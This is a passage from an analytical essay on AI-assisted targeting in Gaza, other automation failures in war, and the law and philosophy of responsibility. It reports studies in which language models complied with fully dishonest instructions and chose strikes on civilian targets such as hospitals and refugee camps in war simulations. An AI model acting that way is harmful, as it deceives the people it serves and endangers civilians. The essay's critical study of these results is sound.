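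The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes both tools more modestly. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. According to the IDF, neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

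That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. The speaker ran the data science centre of the intelligence unit that built these tools. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants, and said the military had used it in 2021 to identify Hamas missile commanders. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the unnamed officers' claim that such a tool existed, but the evidence about how soldiers used it during the war still comes mostly from those officers.

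### The reported figures

The New York Times published the fullest account of the rules for the bombing. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, at least 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The table shows the main figures alongside the military's position.

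| Reported figure | Who reported it | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people flagged at the peak | Four unnamed officers, to +972 Magazine | There is no such kill list, and a name in the database does not make someone a target |
| About 10 per cent flagged wrongly | Unnamed officers, to +972 Magazine, citing an internal check of several hundred names | Its published account gives no error rate and credits the tools with reducing errors |
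| About 20 seconds to review a junior target | One unnamed officer, to +972 Magazine | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior fighter | Two unnamed officers, to +972 Magazine; Kingsley reported an order that set the limit at 20 per strike | The rules changed after 7 October, but officers assess each strike individually |
| More than 100 civilian deaths allowed for some senior commanders | Unnamed officers, to +972 Magazine and Kingsley | It does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm |

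The limit of 20 deaths has the firmest support. The Times reporters reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules. The figure of 20 seconds has much weaker support as a description of the whole army. People who spoke to The Washington Post said that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any.

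Practice seems to have varied between units. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. These accounts could all be true if some units ignored the policy, but that explanation would contradict the officers who told +972 Magazine that, about two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them.

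The news reports are more credible because they agree, but some of the same officers may have spoken to more than one outlet. The officers had reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel.

A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, infers from the 10 per cent error rate that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but nobody has published how many of the flagged people the military attacked, so this is not a death toll. The check also measured whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and people decided what counted as "affiliated".

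### Four choices that people made

Suppose an air force bombs 100 men at home because software flagged them, and the software is wrong about ten of them. Each man has ten civilians in the house, a number one of the Israeli officers used as an example. If everyone in the houses dies, the bombs kill 1,000 bystanders and the ten misidentified men, or 1,010 civilians in total. Perfect software would have prevented ten of the strikes and 110 of the deaths. The other 900 civilians would still have died, because they were in houses with men the software identified correctly.

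These civilians' deaths depend on decisions that people made. In Gaza, the most important were the definition of a target, the score that put someone on the list, the number of civilians officers could risk killing, and the choice to strike people at home.

According to +972 Magazine's sources, in earlier wars the army considered only senior commanders important enough to bomb at home. After 7 October, the military leadership extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. The IDF holds that anyone who belongs to an organised armed group is a lawful target. The ICRC limits this to members whose continuing role is to fight. On either view, the decision to attack ordinary fighters was not unlawful in itself.

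Someone also had to define who counted as a Hamas member for the software. A person who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that their training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Police officers and civil defence workers are normally civilians. Software trained on such examples will flag more people like them, as designed. The main responsibility then belongs to whoever chose or approved the definition in order to select people for attack. A data scientist who did not know the purpose of the list would have a much better defence. A commander who knows that a man drives a fire engine and thinks this makes him a lawful target has made a mistake of law, which is usually a weaker defence than a mistake of fact.

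Officers also chose how high a score had to be for someone to become a target. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more. Another officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of attacks fell. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

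Lowering the software's threshold for naming someone a target adds less certain identifications, so an error rate measured at a higher threshold no longer applies. Anyone who lowers it to meet a quota is knowingly adding doubtful names. That looks like recklessness, which is probably not enough for a conviction at the ICC. Superiors who demanded more targets share the responsibility if they knew their staff would lower the threshold to find them.

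According to Kingsley, at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more. On 8 October, a second order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership removed that limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike to kill a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

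US forces had been stricter in their war against Islamic State. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run it, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. The Israeli limit was unusual by comparison, but that doesn't make it illegal, because no treaty sets a number.

The legality of the order depends on how officers used it. If 20 was a ceiling above which they needed a general's approval, they still had to judge whether each strike below it was proportionate. If 20 was an allowance that applied to any fighter, nobody made that judgment. One officer told +972 Magazine that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF maintains that its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and forbid approval by category.

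If the order set a ceiling, responsibility belongs mainly to the officer who approved a particular strike. If it gave an allowance, the leaders who issued it and the lawyers who endorsed it would bear much of the responsibility for the resulting deaths. Following the order would not automatically excuse the officer, because the Rome Statute excludes that defence when an order is manifestly unlawful.

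An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the IDF bombed suspected militants in their homes "as a first option" because homes were easier to find. The IDF denies having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to UN figures quoted by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families.

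Under the duty to take precautions, convenience is a poor reason to strike a man at home. Finding him there may be less work, but that is different from being unable to find him anywhere else. An officer alerted that a man has entered his house can bomb it or wait until he leaves. Whoever decided that the alert should trigger an attack chose the more dangerous use of that information.

Two strikes on the same man show how much depends on such decisions. In 2014 the Israeli air force attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad. Officers telephoned the neighbours, then dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. By 10 October 2023, the new orders had made roof warnings optional, and a jet bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. According to his brother, the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members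 of his family, including a two-month-old baby. The 2014 warnings had let the target escape, and the law requires a warning only when circumstances permit. But the difference in deaths came from a change in human rules, and no software error is needed to explain it.

### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

On 31 October 2023, Israeli jets bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in northern Gaza. Their target was Ibrahim Biari, whom the Israeli military described as the commander of Hamas's Central Jabalia Battalion and one of the leaders responsible for the 7 October attack. Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer reported in The New York Times in April 2025 that Israeli intelligence had struggled to find him because it believed he was hiding in tunnels. Officers then got his approximate location by using an AI audio tool on his intercepted calls. Their account relies on unnamed Israeli and American officials.

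The bombs destroyed a large part of the neighbourhood. Airwars estimated that the strike killed at least 126 civilians, including 69 children, and perhaps as many as 143, along with 12 to 24 fighters. It found no report of a warning. Munitions experts told the Guardian that the craters pointed to 2,000-pound bunker-busting bombs. The military claimed to have killed Biari and scores of other fighters, while a Hamas spokesman denied that any of its leaders had been in the camp.

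Israeli spokesmen acknowledged that they knew civilians lived there. They blamed the scale of the destruction on the collapse of Hamas's tunnels, which brought down the buildings above. One of them said that the main strike had landed between buildings and that the military had not intended the ground to give way, so the commanders may have expected fewer deaths. However, three officers told Kingsley that Biari was one of a handful of leaders against whom the military approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. If they are right, the death toll was close to what the commanders had accepted in advance.

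The audio tool apparently helped find Biari, as intended. The commanders therefore had evidence that he was in the area, which is relevant to their duty to verify the target. That evidence doesn't establish whether killing him justified the deaths of more than 100 civilians, or whether the commanders could have used smaller bombs, waited for him to move, or warned the residents.

An approximate location can make a strike more dangerous, because an attacker who doesn't know which building to hit may use more or larger bombs. A source told +972 Magazine that this happened two weeks earlier, in the attack on another Hamas commander, Ayman Nofal. The military did not know exactly where he was, so it destroyed several buildings and authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians. In such a case the tool works as specified, but its limited precision results in harm to people on the ground.

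The UN human rights office's *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (2024) examines six Israeli attacks. A summary of the report in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Israeli-Palestinian conflict* lists the Jabalia strike of 31 October as possibly indiscriminate, because the effects of such large explosives cannot be limited to a single military target in a crowded area. Israel's mission to the UN called the analysis "factually, legally, and methodologically flawed", according to Asia News Network (2024). No court has ruled on the strike.

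### When foreseen deaths make a strike a crime

The attack on Biari was lawful if the commanders took all feasible precautions and the civilian deaths they expected were not excessive compared with the advantage of killing him and his fighters and destroying the tunnels. Small changes to the facts would change whether it was lawful.

Suppose the commanders knew that Biari drove out of the camp alone every Thursday. Bombing the camp on a Tuesday would then breach the duty to take precautions, however important he was. Israel would be responsible for the breach as a state, but the Rome Statute has no separate crime of failing to take precautions. Suppose instead that the commanders chose a crowded hour to punish the residents. That would be an attack on civilians, and a war crime, even if the bombs also killed Biari. Or suppose the man in the tunnel was only a lookout. A commander who expected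 100 civilians to die would then probably be guilty of launching a clearly excessive attack.

An ICC prosecutor might never get to argue that the civilian harm was "clearly" excessive, because the charge applies only to international armed conflicts. When the court's judges issued warrants for Israeli leaders in November 2024, they applied the law of international armed conflict between Israel and Palestine, but the law of non-international armed conflict to the fighting between Israel and Hamas. An attack on a Hamas commander may fall under the law of non-international conflict, in which case the charge is unavailable.

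If the charge is available, the prosecutor has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not weigh them the same way. The word "clearly" in the statute gives the commander the benefit of that disagreement. The statute also counts the "overall" advantage, so a defence lawyer can argue that Biari's death disrupted Hamas throughout northern Gaza.

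The Elements of Crimes, a text that guides the ICC's judges, also requires that the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive and, for this crime, that he made that value judgement himself. An officer who applied an allowance of 20 without thinking might argue that he never made that judgement, so a fixed number can protect the people who use it. The text adds that the court must evaluate his judgement based on the information he had, which should make it harder to escape liability by refusing to think.

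Outsiders also seldom know how many deaths the attacker expected. On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike on a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in Gaza City. Two surviving brothers told the Times reporters that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Israeli officers commonly estimated the number of people in a building from phone use in the surrounding area. Most of the neighbourhood had fled, so this method would have suggested that only a few people remained. A commander who believed such an estimate would not have expected 42 deaths. But American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts that month that the method was badly inaccurate, and a commander who knew this would be less believable if he said he had trusted the estimate.

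These obstacles are greatest for strikes on important commanders, which attract the most attention. Ordinary attacks on junior fighters might be easier to prosecute. Three intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the military used only unguided bombs against junior targets flagged by Lavender, to save the more expensive guided ones. One of them called such targets "unimportant people". It is hard to argue that killing a man justified 20 civilian deaths if the military considered him too unimportant for a guided bomb. The military could answer that guided bombs were scarce and that it needed them in case of war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The IDF also told the Guardian that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, and that most of those it uses are precision-guided. Still, a record of which weapon officers thought a target deserved is some of the best evidence of how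 much they valued killing him.

### Does a tool conceal intent?

Some critics suspect that commanders use AI to disguise a decision to kill civilians as a machine's output. The accounts from Israel offer some support for this. Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports for senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. B., who had lost people he knew on 7 October, told +972 Magazine that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier.

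The best experimental evidence that delegating to a machine makes wrongdoing easier comes from a study unrelated to war, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which Nils Köbis and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, chose honest or dishonest examples for the machine to learn from, or set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

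About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to roughly 75 per cent among those who had to write explicit rules and to between 12 and 16 per cent among those who set the dial, with the result for training examples in between. To cheat by writing a rule, a person has to tell the machine to report a one as a six, whereas turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result without spelling out the lie.

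The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for large language models. People did not consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from the humans, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced such compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A military parallel is plausible. A commander can demand 100 targets a day without saying that some of them should be civilians. If he lowers the threshold, a human analyst might object, but software will simply apply the new one. The experiment with the dial suggests that vague goals deserve more suspicion than explicit rules, at least when the person who sets the goal benefits from the result.

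We can't infer from these experiments how often officers would misuse an AI decision-support system, let alone whether any Israeli officer did. The participants were playing for small sums, and no lives were at stake. They acted alone, without orders from a superior or advice from a lawyer, and they kept the profit from cheating, whereas an officer may believe that he is protecting his country. In the die-roll task, the machine also produced the final report, while a decision-support system leaves the approval to a person.

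In the experiments, researchers could still tell what each person intended from where they had set the machine's dial. A targeting system can similarly record who changed a threshold and when, if its designers build in that function and the military preserves the records. In Gaza, the most revealing evidence so far is an order that set how many civilians an officer could risk killing.

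## When the system itself errs

The Israeli military's Lavender software reportedly picked the wrong person about one time in ten, so some of the men it flagged would have been civilians even if every officer had followed the rules. Nobody decided that those particular men should die, but people built, tested and bought the system and chose where to use it, and any of them may have known about the weakness that caused the error.

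### Five kinds of failure

A system misclassifies a real object when it puts it in the wrong category, for example by labelling a school bus a troop carrier. People make this mistake too. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Developers can measure how often a classifier confuses buses with troop carriers. A tester who reports that the system gets one bus in fifty wrong has done his job. The responsibility then lies with whoever accepted that error rate, and with a commander who uses the system on a road full of buses.

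A classifier may also do well in tests and badly in the field because conditions have changed. Suppose developers train one on summer pictures of a dry province where only the army covers its lorries. In winter, farmers cover theirs too, and the classifier may mistake their lorries for military ones. To foresee this error, someone has to know both where the pictures came from, as the developers do, and where the system is being sent, as the commander does. A procurement office that doesn't pass on the test conditions therefore shares the blame.

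Sometimes the computer has the right information but the display misleads the person reading it. Crootof blames a confusing navigation interface for the destroyer USS John S. McCain's 2017 accident, in which ten sailors died. Designers are best placed to prevent such errors, because they can watch tired crews use the screens before the system is used in combat. Commanders who hear complaints about a display and do nothing are responsible too.

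An enemy can also deceive the system. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight Marines got past software trained to detect them. Crootof writes that some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one acted like a fir tree. In war, fighters might fit an ordinary bus with a transmitter that imitates a missile launcher. If an attacker then bombed the passengers, those fighters would bear much of the blame. But every army expects its enemy to try such tricks, so an army that never hired a team to fool its own system can't call the result unforeseeable.

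Finally, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, sometimes invent information. A model that summarises 40 intercepted calls might write that a family "left on Sunday" although no caller mentioned it. Unlike a blurred photograph, an invented sentence shows no visible sign that it is unreliable. Developers and military buyers know that models do this, even if they can't predict a particular false sentence. An analyst can catch the error if the software links each claim to a call and he has time to listen, but staff who bought the model because they had no time for the calls may not check.

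### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, about seven minutes before the Vincennes fired.

Crootof names automation bias as a primary cause. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and the crew believed it despite contrary data, such as the fighter being half the size of a passenger plane. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter.

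According to the ship's recordings, the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported a military code and, shortly before the launch, said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The inquiry thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment set to read signals from the airfield. It attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to the crew's expectation of an Iranian attack, which intelligence had warned about.

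The display made these errors easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, an operator had to read a series of numbers on a small screen and compare them. Later analysts pointed out that the system had also changed the airliner's track number while combining data from several ships, and that the old number was then reassigned to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct figures for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

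David Carlson, the captain of a nearby American frigate, later wrote that he had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Someone with similar information could therefore reach the correct conclusion, though Carlson's ship was not in the gun battle. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, although the United States later compensated the victims' families.

The equipment met its specification, so the shootdown was not a system malfunction, but the people who wrote that specification had left out something a captain needed to see at a glance. Automation bias is a doubtful explanation for the crew's mistake, because a crew that had relied only on the computer's altitude readings would have known that the plane was climbing. An investigator would have to examine both the screens and the last order to fire to find the designers' mistake and the crew's.

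### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers in American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified two allied aircraft, and the batteries shot them down, killing three airmen. The dead were not civilians, but the same kind of error could have brought down an airliner.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might use. It also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked some of the codes and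 communications that might have revealed the error. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system reported his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The military analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready as a precaution while the battery was in automatic mode, and that the missiles then launched without an order to fire.

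The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. If each sortie had passed every unit once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error with a one-in-a-million chance per encounter would be expected two or three times. A planner could therefore have predicted that some crew might shoot down a friendly aircraft, even though no crew could have predicted that it would shoot down a particular Tornado.

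John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, has written that earlier tests revealed the system's tendency to misclassify aircraft and that the army did not deal with it adequately. It makes little sense to hold the crew that killed the Tornado's airmen mainly responsible because they pressed the button. They had a minute to act, while the engineers who set the criteria and the officers who sent the system to war without better training had years.

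### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. An early report, prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August. The fullest account of it elsewhere is *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza. Ukrainian investigators told the newspaper that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones they examined had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could examine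 the terrain pictures it used for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it was trained to attack.

The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that when the drone arrives, its software picks an object there that it is trained to recognise. On 6 July that object was probably a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target.

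This evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the result. The Times reporters photographed the computers inside two similar drones, but their article did not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. Ukrainian specialists had found such drones before. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that one Molniya had "only a camera and a computer". It is less certain which object, if any, the software had picked when the drone exploded.

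Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, which is true only if landmines are excluded.

The navigation error that made the drone miss its target may have changed who died, but the plan had already put civilians in danger. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have flown round the building and hit a propane tank at a petrol station in the afternoon, with customers at the pumps. That might well have killed more people.

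People made several of the decisions in that plan. The operators reportedly chose the station. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and it becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If the operators knew of no military use, they deliberately attacked a civilian object, and the software selected only which part of it to hit. Someone also chose to train the software to recognise propane tanks, which stand behind restaurants and houses as well as at fuel depots.

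Drones had struck petrol stations in the city twice in the previous fortnight. UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia* reports that a strike on 23 June injured a 23-year-old woman, and Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones and KAB bombs* describes a fire at another station on 26 June. Neither report identifies the drones as autonomous, but the earlier attacks make it less likely that the station struck on 6 July was chosen at random.

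The case would be closer to a malfunction if army lorries had been refuelling at the station, the operators had checked that no customers were there, and the drone had veered into a house after passing every test. The operators might then have acted lawfully, and investigators would need to look at the developers. But the commander would still have decided to try out an experimental weapon over a city. Nobody had a reliable error rate for it, and nobody could call it back because it had no antenna. A prosecutor relying on *Galić* could argue that the commander knew of the risk to civilians and accepted it.

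Ukraine is also testing autonomous drones. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has used them against fuel storage sites and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that the country's former defence minister said no civilians had died. Nobody has independently confirmed this, but using an unproven weapon against a military vehicle in a field is less dangerous to civilians than using it against a city petrol station.

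### Language models that choose civilian targets

A language model can recommend an unlawful strike even when it has identified the target correctly. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

In each simulation, copies of one model played the leaders of six fictional countries for 14 turns. One country had just launched a surprise attack on another. Every turn, each leader chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on dual-use infrastructure such as bridges and power plants, and the other five on civilian targets: a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area. The prompt included an instruction to treat decisions as if they had real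 consequences for human lives. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Turns with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | Turns with a civilian strike, days 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
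| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 0% | 12.7% |

Six leaders with three actions a turn could take 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian strike for only about one in 70 possible actions. Such strikes would still add up over a long campaign. They also became more common as the crisis went on, so a buyer who tested only the first few days would have found the models much safer than they were later. Attacks on civilians did not clearly vary by region. The models averaged 15 to 17 strikes per simulation on dual-use infrastructure, and some of those strikes could be lawful.

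None of these civilian strikes resulted from misclassification. The list of options described the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", and some models chose such strikes anyway. This failure is easier to prevent than an error in reading a blurred photograph, because an engineer can remove hospitals from the list. However, real targets don't come with such accurate labels, and a model may recommend striking a "logistics hub" that is actually a hospital.

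Drinkall warns that the set-up probably influenced the results. Half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The sample was also small, at 30 simulations per model. The models played national leaders, one of them an ambitious aggressor, whereas a decision-support system would advise a staff officer. The published prompt did not mention the law of war. There was no human comparison, so we can't tell whether officers playing the same game would have chosen fewer civilian targets. The models were off-the-shelf versions, and military versions may behave differently.

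In a later study, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The best closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models designed for limited hardware, which an army might run on a laptop at the front, broke it in up to about 70 per cent of cases. Asking models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced violations. The models Drinkall tested had also given reasons, but the prompt limited these to fewer than 30 words.

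In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US rules for war and military ethics. GPT-4o averaged 95.4 per cent, yet in Drinkall's simulations it attacked civilian targets in about a third of the runs. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a high score on a written exam is weak evidence that a model will apply the rules in a crisis.

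In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis and reported sophisticated strategic reasoning. The experiment was about deterrence and escalation, so we can't infer from it whether newer models would respect the legal limits that Drinkall's models broke.

An officer who approved a strike on a hospital because a model recommended it would remain responsible for that decision. A procurement official who picks a model without testing it on long campaigns has also made a decision about civilian lives. Drinkall similarly argues that the choice of model matters because some models carry much higher legal and moral risks than others.

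### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In every case so far, somebody could have foreseen at least part of the danger. But some philosophers think that machines that act more independently will eventually kill people without anyone being responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

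1. An army may wage war only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. For the deaths of these soldiers, the candidates are the programmers, the commander who sent the aircraft and the machine itself.
3. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could not predict.
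4. The commander is not responsible, because he did not choose the target and could not control the choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that if nobody will answer for killing a person, that person's death counts for no more than a pest's. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are not fully responsible for what they do.

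The aircraft in the story has far more freedom than the weapons and software in the cases above. The Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly searched for an object at a place people had chosen, and an AI decision-support system kills nobody until someone approves its recommendation. The fourth premise is therefore weak in those cases. It becomes stronger if a commander cannot understand the recommendation, has no time to check it and has no warning that it might be wrong.

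### Three replies to Sparrow

One reply is that the commander is responsible for using the machine even if he could not predict what it would do. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't tell which child it will bite, but he is still to blame for the bite. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products. People must decide how reliable the product has to be, and others must build and use it to that standard. Anyone who sets the standard too low or ignores it is to blame. If everyone has met a reasonable standard and the weapon still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame, but Simpson and Müller don't think this makes the weapon wrong to use.

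That last step denies Sparrow's first premise, which is plausible to do for a bridge, since bridges occasionally fail however well engineers design them. But the people who accept the risk of a bridge usually use it, while civilians near a battlefield had no say in the reliability of the enemy's drones and seldom benefit from them. An army that wants to rely on this reply should at least publish the error rate it considers acceptable, and if it has never set one, someone is to blame for that omission.

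Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that military responsibility is already shared along the chain of command, in which superiors answer for the conditions they create. Sparrow asks whether any one of three candidates is fully responsible, but each may be partly responsible. In the Tornado case, the engineers chose broad criteria, the army trained the crew poorly, and the crew fired quickly.

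When many people share responsibility, the blame each one deserves may add up to too little for the harm done. Suppose ten people each make a small, forgivable mistake, and together the mistakes kill a family of five. Each person may deserve a mild reprimand, but ten mild reprimands seem a poor response to five deaths. Sharing responsibility works better when one of the ten could see how the mistakes combined. A programme manager who received the test results, the training records and the crews' complaints bears more responsibility than anyone who knew of only one of them.

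A third group of philosophers separates blame from answerability, the duty to explain what happened and respond to those harmed. A lorry driver who carefully obeys every rule but kills a child who runs into the road has done nothing wrong, yet we would think badly of him if he drove on. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that commanders could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejects this in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), arguing that people can instead make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, without pretending to be guilty.

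Kiener's version is fairer, because punishing a careful commander for an unforeseeable error would add another injustice. It is also easier to abuse, because a general can announce that he takes full responsibility, answer no questions and keep his job. To be meaningfully answerable, he would have to release the relevant records, explain the error to the families and change whatever caused it. Crootof takes a similar approach to the law. She accepts that nobody should be criminally liable for a genuine accident, but wants other forms of accountability to give armies a reason to prevent future accidents.

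Answerability doesn't fully satisfy Sparrow's first premise if he means that someone must deserve punishment. But on that reading, ordinary warfare would also be impermissible, as Heller's example of the bombardier and the unexpected wind shows. Sparrow's argument is more convincing against a weapon whose users gave up control they could have kept, and in that case we can blame them for giving it up.

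### Why the nearest operator may take the blame

When a system's failure has many causes, people may blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a crash, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

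One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted as if the valve was closed and made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Elish objects that the operators' mistakes, which she doesn't deny, drew attention away from the designs that had made those mistakes likely.

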